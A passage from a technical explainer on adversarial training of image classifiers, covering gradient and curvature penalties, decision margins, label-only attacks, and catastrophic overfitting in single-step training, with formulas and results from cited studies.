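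Deep networks seem to lose useless sensitivity in a similar way. Shah, Jain and Netrapalli (2021), in *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?*, built images from two blocks in random order, one containing a handwritten digit and the other a patch with no information about the class. The gradient of the predicted class's logit was large on both blocks in ordinarily trained networks, but only on the digit in adversarially trained ones. The penalty should produce this result, because sensitivity to the patch helps an attacker without improving accuracy.

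### A confident model can have a tiny loss gradient

The penalty in the first-order formula applies to the gradient of the loss, but the margin depends on the gradient of the logit gap. The two can differ enormously. Write g_k for the gap between the correct class's logit and that of a rival class k, and p_k for the probability the model gives that rival. For the cross-entropy loss,

$$\nabla_x L = -\sum_{k \ne y} p_k \, \nabla_x g_k .$$

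The loss gradient is a sum of gap gradients, each weighted by the probability p_k of the corresponding incorrect class. If the model is nearly certain of the correct class, every p_k is close to zero and the loss gradient almost disappears (saturation), however steep the gaps are.

Multiplying w and b by ten in the linear example raises the score to 8 and the probability of the correct class to 0.9997. The ℓ1 norm of the loss gradient drops from 9.5 to 0.10, even though the norm of the score's gradient rises from 30.72 to 307.2. The margin is still 6.6/255. The first-order formula predicts a worst-case loss of 0.0036, but the attack lowers the score from 8 to −1.64, where the loss is 1.8, about 500 times the prediction.

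Something similar happens in real networks. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues attacked an ordinarily trained ResNet-50 (a convolutional network) with ten steps of PGD, and it still classified 0.25% of the images correctly. On those images the ℓ1 norm of the loss gradient averaged 0.030, compared with 3,021 on the rest. But AutoAttack reduced the network's accuracy to 0.00%, so it was not robust on those images either. The most likely explanation is that the network was so confident on them that the gradient was too small to guide PGD.

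A model cannot lower its adversarial training loss just by scaling up its scores to become more confident. The inner attack uses only the sign of each gradient entry, so it takes full-length steps even when the gradient is tiny, and the loss at the end point is high. Nøkland (2015) made this point about one-step training in *Improving Back-Propagation by Adding an Adversarial Gradient*, noting that learning continues as the clean loss approaches zero, unless the input gradient is exactly zero. Scaling up the scores does, however, reduce a direct penalty on the loss gradient.

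For a confident model, it is better to linearise the gap g than the loss. The worst gap within the budget is approximately g − ε‖∇g‖, using the dual norm. Substituting this into the loss gives the exact worst-case loss for logistic regression at any level of confidence. Training can improve the worst gap by increasing g or reducing ‖∇g‖. Scaling up the scores does not help if the worst gap is negative, because it makes that gap more negative.

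### Gradients grow with the number of inputs

Ordinary training starts from large input gradients, so adversarial training has a lot to reduce. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues explain this with a single unit connected to d inputs. Standard initialisation gives each weight a typical size of 1/√d, which keeps the variation in the unit's output about the same for any number of inputs. An ℓ∞ attack of size ε shifts the output by ε times the sum of the weights' absolute values, which is about ε × d × 1/√d, or ε√d. Going from a 32 × 32 image to a 224 × 224 one multiplies the number of inputs by 49 and the effect of the attack by 7. Goodfellow and colleagues had predicted growth in proportion to d because they did not account for the weights getting smaller as d increases.

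Their theorems extend the argument to deep ReLU networks, both fully connected and convolutional, under several assumptions. The weights must have mean zero and a variance of 2 divided by the number of inputs to the unit. They must also be uncorrelated within a unit and independent between layers, and each ReLU must output zero half the time regardless of the weights. Under these assumptions, the ℓ1 norm of the loss gradient grows as √d, almost independently of the architecture. The assumptions are reasonable for a freshly initialised network but not for a trained one, so experiments are needed to find out what happens after training. The theorems also do not cover residual connections.

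To test it, Simon-Gabriel and colleagues enlarged CIFAR-10 images to up to 256 × 256 pixels by copying pixels, and trained a separate network for each size. After ordinary training, the gradient norm still grew as √d, although clean accuracy was the same at every size. Copied pixels add no information, so a network could average them and be no more sensitive than before. Ordinary training did not find this solution, but PGD training came close. With a large enough training budget, the gradient norm no longer depended on image size, though clean accuracy began to fall at about the same budget.

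They also found that, as training went on, gradient norms fell on the training images but rose on test images. The worst-case loss includes only training images, so the objective doesn't directly keep gradients small anywhere else.

### Adversarial training as a penalty on the Jacobian

The loss gradient combines the gradients of all the logits, so it can be small even where a small perturbation would change the prediction. Suppose the correct class has a logit of 2 and two rivals have logits of 10t and −10t, where t is the distance moved along some direction. At t = 0 the rivals are equally probable, so their contributions cancel and the loss gradient is zero. But moving 0.2 either way reaches a decision boundary.

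The Jacobian J is a matrix with one row per logit. Each row is that logit's input gradient, so for CIFAR-10, J has 10 rows and 3,072 columns. The (p, q) operator norm of J is the largest ℓq norm that Jv can have when v has an ℓp norm of 1. This is the largest singular value of J when both norms are ℓ2, and the largest ℓ1 norm of any row when both are ℓ∞.

Roth, Kilcher and Hofmann (2019), in *Adversarial Training is a Form of Data-dependent Operator Norm Regularization*, prove that adversarial training amounts to penalising this norm at each training image, under three conditions:

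- The whole perturbation set lies inside one linear piece of a ReLU network.
- The attacker's loss is the ℓq norm of the difference between the clean and perturbed logits.
- The attack's step size goes to infinity.

Inside one linear piece, the change in the logits is exactly Jδ, so the largest change an attacker can cause is ε times the operator norm of J. The rest of the proof shows how PGD finds this maximum. Each attack step multiplies the current perturbation by J on the forward pass and by its transpose on the backward pass, then rescales it. With an infinite step size, each step keeps only the newest direction, so PGD becomes the power method, a standard algorithm for finding the direction that a matrix stretches most.

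Practical training does not satisfy these conditions. Step sizes are finite and the usual loss is cross-entropy, though the stability term in TRADES also compares clean and perturbed outputs. In an ordinary network, the perturbation set also spans many linear pieces. Roth and colleagues argue that the Jacobian only needs to be approximately constant. They found that it was in their adversarially trained networks, for perturbations up to the training budget, but not in ordinary networks. The theorem therefore probably describes the end of adversarial training better than the beginning.

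Their experiments support the equivalence at modest budgets. They trained CIFAR-10 networks with a penalty on the largest singular value at each image, tuned to match the clean accuracy of adversarial training. The two methods were equally robust to ten-step attacks over a range of budgets. Penalising the largest singular value of each layer's weights did little, because that bound covers the whole input space, including regions with no data. However, they trained with the smallest budget at which attacks fooled the ordinary network on almost every image, and a linear approximation is more accurate at small budgets. The per-image penalty also takes as much computation as PGD training.

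Newer work looks for Jacobian penalties that require less computation. *Matrix-Free Two-to-Infinity and One-to-Two Norms Estimation* (2025) cites this theorem as motivation for penalising the largest row ℓ2 norm. It reports better accuracy under FGSM and PGD attacks on CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet. Updating the penalty only once every few iterations keeps the added computation negligible.

### Penalising the gradient directly

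If adversarial training were only a gradient penalty, one could add that penalty to the ordinary loss and skip the inner attack. Ross and Doshi-Velez proposed such a penalty as a defence in 2018, using the squared ℓ2 norm of the loss gradient. Finlay and Oberman (2019), in *Scaleable input gradient regularization for adversarial robustness*, describe the early evidence as mixed and say that no gradient penalty method had matched multi-step adversarial training.

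The squared-norm penalty comes from a different kind of attacker, who has no fixed budget but maximizes the loss minus ‖δ‖²/(2c), where δ is the perturbation. If we ignore curvature, the best attack raises this objective by c/2 times the squared dual norm of the gradient. This attacker makes larger changes where the gradient is steeper, so the penalty falls most heavily on the images with the steepest gradients.

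Training with the penalty requires differentiating an input gradient with respect to the parameters. Double backpropagation does this exactly but is slow on large networks. Finlay and Oberman instead compute the gradient's direction, evaluate the loss a short distance h in that direction, divide the change in loss by h, and square the result. This resembles one-step adversarial training with a very small step. For ℓ∞ attacks on CIFAR-10, their h of 0.01 changes each colour value by less than a tenth of one level, so the penalty measures the slope very close to the image and captures little of the loss's curvature across an attack budget of 8 levels.

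The table gives Finlay and Oberman's CIFAR-10 results at 8/255 and the ImageNet results of Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues at 4/255. For each of 1,000 images, Finlay and Oberman used the best of several attacks, including one that needs no gradients. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues used AutoAttack.

| Study | Training method | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
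| Finlay and Oberman | Squared ℓ1 penalty | 91.0% | 41.3% | 5.2 hours |
| | PGD, 7 steps, at 2/255 | 93.8% | 46.1% | 10.8 hours |
| | PGD, 7 steps, at 8/255 | 83.7% | 54.0% | 12.1 hours |
| Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues | ℓ1 penalty | 77.8% | 51.6% | 1.85 seconds per batch |
| | PGD, 3 steps, at 4/255 | 77.2% | 56.1% | 2.94 seconds per batch |

Finlay and Oberman report a gap of about 5% between the penalty and adversarial training. That matches the network trained at 2/255, but the one trained at 8/255 is 12.7 points ahead of the penalised network. The 2/255 network is probably the fairer comparison, because its clean accuracy is closer to the penalised network's. It also did better than the penalised network on both measures, so on this evidence the penalty's main advantage is speed. Finlay and Oberman also trained a ResNet-50 on ImageNet with an ℓ2 penalty in 34 hours, compared with 20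 for ordinary training, but they had no adversarially trained network to compare it with.

The ImageNet result is much closer. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues penalised the plain ℓ1 norm, at 1.5 times the weight the first-order formula implies, and trained only on unperturbed images. Their network reached 92% of the robust accuracy of PGD training in 63% of the time. Increasing the weight raised robust accuracy to 52.5% but lowered clean accuracy by about 1.5 points.

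The gap between the two methods widens with the attack, from 0.4 points at 1/255 to 1.2 at 2/255 and 4.5 at 4/255. One would expect this if the penalty misses curvature, although the researchers acknowledge that PGD training at 1/255 or 2/255 might have done better against the smaller attacks. The small gap under weak attacks also helps explain why Simon-Gabriel and colleagues found that gradient penalties and PGD training gave nearly identical trade-offs between accuracy and vulnerability on CIFAR-10, since they attacked with a budget of 0.5% of the pixel range, or about 1.3/255.

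The penalty is also more sensitive than PGD training to the choice of network. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues trained versions of a ResNet-50 that differed only in the activation function, the nonlinear step between layers. With the smooth GELU function, the penalty gave 30.0% robust accuracy and PGD training gave 32.6%. With ReLU, PGD training still gave 31.6%, but the penalised network had only 6.8% robust accuracy and 16.9% clean accuracy.

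The researchers' explanation for the poor robustness and the collapse in clean accuracy is that the penalty is not differentiable in a ReLU network, so gradient descent on it may fail. The kinks in ReLU networks could also hide steep slopes just beyond the image, but that would explain only the poor robustness. The researchers also found that training crashed, even with smooth activations, if the learning rate started too high or the optimiser did not adapt its step sizes. However, Finlay and Oberman had trained ReLU networks successfully with their finite-difference penalty, so ReLU does not rule out the approach altogether.

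Even a successfully reduced gradient is not enough for robustness. Finlay and Oberman show that no perturbation of size ε can change a correct prediction if

$$\frac{g(x) - \omega(\varepsilon)}{\lVert \nabla_x g(x) \rVert_*} \ge \varepsilon ,$$

where g is the gap between the model's outputs for the correct class and its strongest rival, ‖·‖ with a star is the dual norm, and ω(ε) is the largest error that the linear approximation makes within the budget. This is the earlier margin estimate with a deduction for curvature. A penalty that shrinks the gap along with the gradient achieves nothing, and neither does one that leaves ω(ε) larger than the gap. Since ω(ε) is a maximum over all inputs, Finlay and Oberman could only estimate it by sampling, so in practice the bound is a guide and not a guarantee. A small measured gradient may also be a sign of gradient masking, where the gradient misleads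 the attack and adversarial examples are still there.

Multi-step training avoids part of this problem because it evaluates the loss at the far end of the perturbation, where the loss already reflects any curvature along the way. *Adversarial Training Without Input Gradients via Low-Rank Householder Expansions* (2026) shows that newer penalties still have this limitation. Its method penalises sensitivity along only seven directions in a 784-dimensional input space, recomputed at each training step. Removing those directions from adversarial perturbations eliminates about two thirds of the perturbations' effect, while removing seven random directions does almost nothing. Training takes about as much compute as 2.8 PGD steps, but multi-step adversarial training is still substantially better at large perturbation budgets.

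Adversarial training has also improved on the ImageNet figures in the table. *VanillaBench* (2026) lists models with up to 64% robust accuracy under AutoAttack at 4/255, compared with 51.6% for the penalised transformer, although some of that gap comes from differences in architecture and training recipe.

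## Measuring the change in margins, gradients and boundaries

Measuring what adversarial training changed in a network requires comparing it with an ordinarily trained network that has the same architecture and training data. The test images should come from a held-out set, because Simon-Gabriel and colleagues saw gradient norms fall on training images while they rose on test images. It also helps to use only images that both networks classify correctly. The margin of a misclassified image measures how far it must move to leave the wrong class, so a large margin there does not indicate robustness.

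### Comparing two networks

The norm of the input gradient is the quickest thing to measure, but it depends on the model's confidence and the scale of its scores. It is better to divide the logit gap by the norm of the gap's gradient. This is the margin estimate from earlier, which assumes the slope is constant all the way to the boundary.

A minimum-norm attack does without that assumption. PGD looks for the highest loss within a fixed budget, while a minimum-norm attack looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the prediction. DeepFool, a widely used attack of this kind, applies the margin estimate repeatedly. It treats every logit gap as linear, picks the rival class whose boundary appears nearest, and moves straight to that boundary. For a gap g and the ℓ2 norm, the step is

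$$\delta = -\frac{g(x)}{\lVert \nabla_x g(x) \rVert_2^2}\, \nabla_x g(x) .$$

If the prediction has not changed, DeepFool computes new gradients at the new point and takes another step.

The length of the total perturbation is an upper bound on the margin, since a shorter one may exist. The bound is probably looser for ordinary networks, whose boundaries are more curved, so the comparison may understate how much adversarial training increased the margin. Gradient masking can cause the opposite error, because following misleading gradients makes the measured margins too large.

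Average margins can also mislead. Suppose network A has margins of 0.01 on half its images and 0.09 on the rest, and network B has a margin of 0.04 on all of them. A has the higher average, but at a budget of 0.031 an attacker can flip half of A's predictions and none of B's. It is better to report the whole distribution, or at least the share of margins above the budget.

Curvature requires two gradients, one at the image and one a short step away. For a direction z of length 1 and a step of length h,

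$$\text{curvature along } z \approx \frac{\lVert \nabla_x L(x+hz) - \nabla_x L(x) \rVert_2}{h} .$$

The step used to measure curvature should not be too small. The logits of a ReLU network are linear within each piece, so an infinitesimal step shows no curvature in them, even if the slope changes sharply at the next kink. The direction also matters, because the loss curves strongly in only a few directions and a random one will mostly miss them. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa*, step along the sign of the loss gradient, which tends to be a direction of high curvature.

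The curvature of the loss also depends on confidence. In the earlier linear example, where the score was 0.8, the curvature of the loss along the weight vector is 0.066. Multiplying the weights and bias by ten lowers it to 0.010 without moving or bending the boundary. Dividing the change in the gap's gradient by that gradient's norm at x instead gives a measure that does not depend on the scale of the scores.

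Salvatore and colleagues report that robust CIFAR-10 networks typically give their prediction a probability of 60% to 70% on images they classify correctly, while ordinary networks often give 95% or more. If only two classes compete, a probability of 65% corresponds to a logit gap of 0.62 and a probability of 95% to a gap of 2.94. If the gap shrinks from 2.94 to 0.62, its gradient must shrink by a factor of about 9.5 for the margin to double. Low confidence is not evidence of robustness, because dividing the logits by a constant greater than 1 also lowers confidence.

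### Margins over the course of training

Mickisch, Assion and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Decision Boundary of Deep Neural Networks*, used DeepFool to track margins during training. After every epoch, they measured the average ℓ2 and ℓ∞ margins of 1,000 randomly chosen training images and 1,000 test images. When DeepFool failed on an image, they added Gaussian noise and tried again until it succeeded.

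In ordinary training on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST (small greyscale pictures of clothing), the average margin jumped after the first epoch, then declined and never returned to that peak. Training and test images had similar margins. The decline continued late in training, when accuracy was barely changing, so longer ordinary training may make a network less robust.

Mickisch and colleagues then replaced half of each training batch with PGD examples and kept the architecture and loss the same. On Fashion-MNIST, the margins still fell slightly after the first epoch, but they started falling later and stayed much higher. On MNIST they rose, and the average ℓ2 margin was nearly twice as large as after ordinary training. The same architecture can therefore keep larger margins, which is evidence that ordinary networks don't lack the capacity for them. Overfitting doesn't explain the shrinking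 margins well either, because they shrank while test error was still improving.

Mickisch and colleagues describe running DeepFool on class probabilities rather than logits, which may distort the measurement. Probabilities flatten out when a network is confident, so DeepFool may step too far and report too large a margin. Confidence usually grows during ordinary training, so this error would make the margins appear to rise and is unlikely to explain the decline.

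The PGD attack in training used an ℓ∞ budget, yet the ℓ2 margins also grew. Some transfer is expected because halving all the weights of a linear classifier without changing its score doubles both margins. But the ℓ2 margin can grow much less than the ℓ∞ margin. Suppose we replace the earlier classifier's 3,072 weights of size 0.01 with 100 weights of size 0.05, and the image's score stays at 0.8. The ℓ∞ margin grows from 0.026 to 0.16, a factor of six, while the ℓ2 margin grows only from 1.44 to 1.6. Mickisch and colleagues report adversarial training only on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, and they cite earlier work in which robustness did not transfer well between norms.

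Images that a network misclassified were much closer to the boundary than correctly classified images, and their margins kept shrinking even in adversarial training. The researchers propose that the loss pulls the boundary towards misclassified images to correct the mistakes, while PGD examples push it away from images already on the right side.

### Curvature before and after

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues took ResNet-18 networks trained on CIFAR-10 and on SVHN, a set of house-number photographs, and fine-tuned them on DeepFool examples for 20 and 10 epochs respectively. Fine-tuning, instead of training new networks, made it easier to attribute any change to the adversarial examples. The researchers then estimated the eigenvalues of the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to the input, at 100 test images. Each eigenvalue is the curvature along one direction.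 Only a few eigenvalues were large in the ordinary networks, and fine-tuning greatly reduced those few.

The flattening also shows up in attack results. The table gives the accuracy of the CIFAR-10 network under ℓ∞ attacks at 4/255.

| Attack | Ordinary network | After adversarial fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 38.0% | 61.0% |
| DeepFool | 11.0% | 57.5% |
| PGD, 7 steps | 0.5% | 57.2% |
| PGD, 20 steps | 0.2% | 56.9% |

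Increasing the attack from one step to 20 lowered the ordinary network's accuracy by 37.8 points and the fine-tuned network's by only 4.1. When the loss is nearly linear across the perturbation budget, the gradient at the image points towards the worst perturbation, so further steps do little to strengthen the attack.

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues also derive how curvature affects the margin. They approximate the loss of a two-class model by a quadratic around x. Let c be the increase in loss needed to flip the prediction, and ν the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian. If the gradient points along the most curved direction, the ℓ2 margin under this approximation is

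$$\frac{\lVert \nabla_x L \rVert_2}{\nu}\left(\sqrt{1 + \frac{2\nu c}{\lVert \nabla_x L \rVert_2^2}} - 1\right).$$

When c and the gradient norm both equal 1, a loss with no curvature gives a margin of 1. A curvature of 4 reduces the margin to 0.5, and a curvature of 12 reduces it to 0.33, although the loss and its gradient at the image are the same in all three cases. If the gradient doesn't point in the most curved direction, the formula gives only a lower bound on the margin. The cosine of the angle between these two directions averaged 0.43 before fine-tuning and 0.90 after, compared with about 0.02 for random directions.

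To test whether low curvature causes robustness or merely accompanies it, the researchers penalised curvature directly. Their method, CURE, adds a penalty to the ordinary loss equal to the squared change in the loss gradient along a short step, and never trains on adversarial examples. After 20 epochs of fine-tuning with this penalty, a wide residual network had 83.1% clean accuracy and 41.4% robust accuracy against 20-step PGD at 8/255. The published figures for Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained network were 87.3% and 45.8%. For ResNet-18, CURE reached 36.3% robust accuracy, compared with 43.7% for adversarial training. An attack that needs no gradients was less successful than PGD against the wide CURE network, which makes gradient masking a less likely explanation for its robustness.

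This is fairly good evidence that flattening the loss produces much of the robustness, but it does not isolate the effect of curvature, because a network can also lower the penalty by shrinking its gradients everywhere. The researchers acknowledge that the remaining gap to adversarial training could come from higher-order effects or poor tuning.

The finding is compatible with Goodfellow and colleagues' explanation, even though they attributed adversarial examples to networks being too linear. In their argument, the damage comes from many small slopes adding up, so a nearly linear function with a gentle slope is robust. Adversarial training makes the loss both gentler and more linear.

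### Margins in different directions

A single margin gives the distance to the boundary only in the direction where the boundary is nearest. *Hold me tight! Influence of discriminative features on deep network boundaries* (Ortiz-Jiménez, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, 2020) restricted DeepFool to chosen sets of directions and measured the ℓ2 margin in each set.

The first test used artificial inputs with 100 dimensions, where one direction determined the class and the other 99 contained only noise. A deep network trained on these inputs had a median margin of 2.5 along the informative direction and 12.4 across the other 99. In three random directions taken together, the median margin was 27.9, so measuring only in random directions would have overestimated the distance to the boundary.

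For photographs, they used the discrete cosine transform, which writes an image as a sum of wave patterns. Low frequencies describe gradual changes across the image, and high frequencies describe changes from one pixel to the next. Ordinary MNIST and ImageNet networks had small margins at low frequencies and large ones at high frequencies. The margins of CIFAR-10 networks were more even across frequencies.

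This pattern could come from the architecture rather than the data, so the researchers swapped low and high frequencies in every image and trained new networks. On MNIST and ImageNet, the pattern of margins largely reversed. They also trained a network on CIFAR-10 images with the high frequencies removed. It became insensitive to high frequencies but still classified 89.7% of the original test images correctly, compared with 93.0% for the ordinary network. The ordinary network classified only 27.5% of the filtered images correctly, so it had evidently learned to depend on high frequencies that it mostly didn't need.

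Adversarial training with ℓ2 PGD raised margins at all frequencies, and most at high frequencies on all three datasets. This is odd for ImageNet, because the ordinary network's margin at high frequencies was already much larger than the perturbations used in training, so no attack of that size could have changed a prediction by altering high frequencies alone.

An attacker can of course combine frequencies, but even then the extra margin is almost useless. For a linear classifier, the margins m₁ and m₂ in two orthogonal sets of directions combine as

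$$\frac{1}{m^2} = \frac{1}{m_1^2} + \frac{1}{m_2^2} .$$

If the margin is 0.5 at low frequencies and 5 at high ones, the overall margin is 0.498. Making the network completely insensitive to high frequencies raises this only to 0.5. The extra margin at high frequencies may still reduce accuracy on clean images if the network has stopped using features that help classify them.

The perturbations used in adversarial training on CIFAR-10 had their energy concentrated at low frequencies, which doesn't explain where the extra margin appears. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues argue that small shifts in the training images can stop a network from detecting a feature, which makes the network insensitive to it. To support this, they trained networks on artificial data with two features that could each separate the classes. When the simpler feature separated the classes by very little, the networks were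 almost insensitive to it and relied on a complicated pattern in the other feature. Once the simpler feature's size passed 0.5, the networks abruptly switched to it. The researchers also replaced only 100 CIFAR-10 training images with DeepFool examples and fine-tuned an ordinary network. Margins grew greatly around those 100 images in the direction of the original perturbation, but not around 1,000 other training images.

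These experiments show that small changes to training data can move the boundary a long way. The same mechanism might produce the excess margin on ImageNet, but the researchers observed that margin without intervening on its cause.

### Why the gradients look like the object

An ordinary network's input gradient, drawn as a picture with brighter pixels for larger entries, usually looks close to noise, while an adversarially trained network's often shows the outline of the object. The first-order penalty explains part of this difference, because the sensitivity that remains is mostly to pixels relevant to the class. Lower curvature probably helps too, because the gradient at the image then describes a whole neighbourhood rather than one small linear piece.

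A gradient that looks sensible to a person may still be a poor guide to which pixels matter, so Shah and colleagues tested gradients without relying on appearance. They ranked each image's pixels by how large the gradient of the predicted class's logit was at each pixel. They made two new datasets, one keeping only the top-ranked pixels and the other keeping the same number of bottom-ranked pixels, and trained a new network on each. If large gradients mark useful pixels, the network trained on top-ranked pixels should be more accurate.

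Ordinary ResNets failed the test on CIFAR-10 and on a ten-class version of ImageNet whenever the datasets kept less than 40% of the pixels, because the pixels with the smallest gradients were more useful than those with the largest. Ordinary fully connected networks did better on SVHN, but on Fashion-MNIST their rankings were often no better than random ones. Adversarially trained networks generally passed the test on all four datasets, and larger training budgets widened the difference between the highest-ranked and lowest-ranked pixels. One weakness of the test is that the pattern of kept pixels may itself reveal the class, because it depends on the original network's prediction.

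Shah and colleagues attribute the ordinary networks' failures to what they call feature leakage. The large gradients on the uninformative patch became small when the researchers always put the digit at the top of the image. Ordinary networks had apparently been sensitive to that part of the image because other images had a digit there.

This can provably happen in a simplified setting. Each input consists of several blocks, and a signal that determines the class appears in one block chosen at random from the first half. For an infinitely wide network with one hidden layer, there is a maximum-margin classifier whose loss gradient is equally large on every block that could contain the signal and zero on the rest. In a matching experiment with ten input values, five of which could carry the signal, an ordinary network had equal gradients on all five, while a network trained against ℓ∞ perturbations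 of 0.35 had a large gradient only on the one that carried it.

Shah and colleagues leave for future work the question of how adversarial training reduces leakage, but simple arithmetic suggests one way. Suppose the signal is +1 or −1 in one of the five values and the others are 0. A classifier that adds up the five values has equal gradients on all of them, and an attacker who can change each value by up to 0.35 can shift the sum by 1.75 and flip the prediction. If the classifier instead shrinks each value toward zero by 0.35, stopping at zero, before adding, the attacker can lower the signal's contribution from 0.65 to 0.30 but cannot make the other four values contribute anything, so the prediction doesn't change. The gradient is now zero on the four empty values, as in the experiment. Mądry and colleagues' robust MNIST network learned similar thresholds.

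### Attackers who see only the label

A flatter boundary is also easier to map for attackers who can submit images to a model and see the predicted labels, but not the scores or gradients. A common method is to find a point on the boundary, use the labels of nearby points to estimate which way the boundary faces, and use this estimate to find a smaller perturbation. The estimate is more accurate when the boundary is flat.

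Rahmati, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Dai (2021), in *Adversarial Training May Be a Double-Edged Sword*, compared an ordinary ResNet-50 with an adversarially trained one on ImageNet. With full access to the networks, DeepFool needed an ℓ2 perturbation of 0.209 for the ordinary network and 3.618 for the robust one, about 17 times as much. But DeepFool took a median of two steps on the robust network and four on the ordinary one.

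They then ran three label-only attacks on 300 images that both networks classified correctly. The ratio between the perturbations needed for the two networks was lower than 17, and it was lowest when the attacker could submit few images. On the ordinary network, GeoDA, an attack that explicitly assumes a flat boundary, performed about as well as another attack, but on the robust network it found much smaller perturbations with the same number of queries.

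For the same number of queries, every label-only attack still needed larger perturbations on the robust network than on the ordinary one. A low ratio can also arise because a weak attack performs badly on the ordinary network. Suppose an attacker with full access needs a perturbation of 0.2 on the ordinary network and 3.4 on the robust one, while a label-only attacker needs 2 and 10. The ratio falls from 17 to 5, although the label-only attacker needs larger perturbations on both networks. The study also covers only one pair of networks and one norm. Its practical lesson is that label-only tests of a robust model should include an attack that exploits flat boundaries.

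### How much of the input space one class takes up

All the measurements so far start from real images. Salvatore and colleagues instead study the set of all inputs that a network assigns to a class with at least 90% probability, including inputs that don't look like anything recognizable. They sample this set by starting from random noise and following the gradient of the class's log-probability until the probability passes 90%.

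They measure the spread of up to a million samples by the participation ratio. If λ₁, λ₂ and so on are the variances of the samples along their principal directions, this is

$$d = \frac{\big(\sum_j \lambda_j\big)^2}{\sum_j \lambda_j^2} .$$

Samples that vary equally in 20 directions and in no others have a participation ratio of 20. For an ordinary wide residual network on CIFAR-10, with 94.8% clean accuracy and no robust accuracy, the ratio was about 3,060 out of a possible 3,072 for each class. Real images of a class had a ratio of about 10. Another estimate, based on distances between neighbouring samples, gave about 20 for real images and at least 500 for the network's region. On ImageNet, the region for an ordinary ResNet-50 had more than 130,000 dimensions out of a possible 150,528, compared with about 20 for real images.

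Salvatore and colleagues propose that adversarial examples exist because a region that extends in nearly every direction passes close to almost any image, so a small change is enough to enter it. In a simplified model with a randomly placed ellipsoid, the average squared distance from a random image to the ellipsoid drops from about 500 to about 50 as the ellipsoid gains dimensions. But changing every value in an image by 8/255 covers a squared distance of only about 3, so the model explains the direction of the effect better than its size.

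They then compared 18 CIFAR-10 networks from RobustBench. Networks with higher robust accuracy had lower-dimensional regions that were farther from random images. Even in the most robust networks, the regions averaged about 250 dimensions. In a network with 71.1% robust accuracy, the regions for deer, dogs and horses had participation ratios of 80, 133 and 140, and some samples from them were recognisable animals. In Wong and colleagues' single-step network, which had 43.2% robust accuracy, the ratios ranged from 1,397 to 3,016 and the samples looked like noise. A set of ImageNet networks showed the same correlation between robustness and dimension.

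The correlation is consistent, but three features of the study make its cause hard to identify:

- The 90% threshold is not equally demanding for all networks. It is close to the usual confidence of an ordinary network and far above the 60% to 70% of a robust one, so a robust network's region may be smaller partly because the network is less confident. Thresholds matched to each network's typical confidence would help to separate the two effects.
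- The samples start as noise. A million images of pure uniform noise would have a participation ratio of about 3,063, so if an ordinary network needs only a tiny change to reach 90%, its samples inherit almost all their dimensions from the starting points. The measured dimension and the measured distance from noise are then not independent pieces of evidence.
- Sampling sometimes required a different optimiser, added noise or momentum, mostly for the more robust networks. The researchers also left out networks that mask gradients.

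None of the 18 networks was trained specifically to reduce the dimension of these regions, so adversarial training could be lowering the dimension and raising robust accuracy separately. A more direct test would be to penalise the dimension during training, as CURE does for curvature, and check whether robust accuracy rises.

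## Detecting failed training and false robustness

The log of an adversarial training run shows how well the network withstands the inner attack. If that attack stops finding harmful perturbations, the logged results improve while the network becomes easy to fool. In catastrophic overfitting, this happens suddenly, partway through a run. In robust overfitting, the inner attack keeps working, but the robustness gained on training images no longer carries over to new ones. Gradient masking can also make a finished model look more robust than it is.

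### Catastrophic overfitting

In *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, Andriushchenko and Flammarion trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with plain FGSM at 8/255. Around epoch 23, test accuracy against PGD fell from 40.1% to 0.0%, while test accuracy against FGSM jumped from 43.5% to 86.7%. Until then, the average loss under PGD had never been more than 5% above the loss under FGSM, so FGSM's single step had been almost as effective an attack as PGD's multiple steps.

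FGSM assumes that the gradient at an image is a good guide to the whole perturbation set. Gradient alignment tests this assumption by measuring the cosine between the loss gradient at the image and the gradient at a random point in that set. If the loss is linear there, the cosine is 1. During the collapse, it fell from 0.95 to 0.05 within an epoch, so the gradient at the image had become almost useless for predicting the gradient nearby.

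Single-step training allows this because a network can lower its loss on FGSM examples without becoming robust. Suppose that, along the attack direction, the logit gap is 2 at the image, −1 halfway to the perturbation limit, and 2 again at the limit. FGSM takes one full step to the limit, where the network is right and the loss is low. An attack with smaller steps can stop halfway, where the network is wrong. Wong and colleagues found signs of this in a collapsed network, where PGD perturbed inputs by amounts between zero and the limit. On a robust network, most changes were close to the limit.

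Andriushchenko and Flammarion reproduced the collapse even in a tiny network, with a single convolutional layer of four filters, at a perturbation size of 10/255. One filter had become an edge detector that amplifies pixel noise, and its weights kept growing. Setting that filter to zero raised gradient alignment from 0.08 to 0.71. In deep networks, they could not find particular filters that caused the collapse.

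Clean accuracy does not show whether robust accuracy has collapsed. The table shows CIFAR-10 results from Wong and colleagues, with robust accuracy measured at a perturbation size of 8/255 using 50 PGD steps and ten restarts.

| Single-step training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Start at zero, step 8/255 | 85.18% | 0.00% |
| Start at zero, step 8/255, stopped early | 71.14% | 38.86% |
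| Random start, step 8/255 | 85.32% | 44.01% |
| Random start, step 10/255 | 83.81% | 46.06% |
| Random start, step 16/255 | 86.05% | 0.00% |
| Random start, step 16/255, stopped early | 70.93% | 40.38% |

The network with the highest clean accuracy has no robustness. Stopping just before the collapse gives a network with some robustness but about 15 points less clean accuracy, probably because the learning rate is still high then.

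Two experiments by Andriushchenko and Flammarion support the earlier explanation that the random start helps by making perturbations shorter. Wong and colleagues had thought it helped by making them more varied. The first experiment used ten-step PGD training in which every colour value had to move by the full budget. This removed the variety, but robust accuracy was 50.6%, compared with 50.5% for ordinary PGD training. The second shortened the plain FGSM step from 8/255 to 7/255, without any randomness. With early stopping, this gave 45.4%, compared with 45.6% with a random start.

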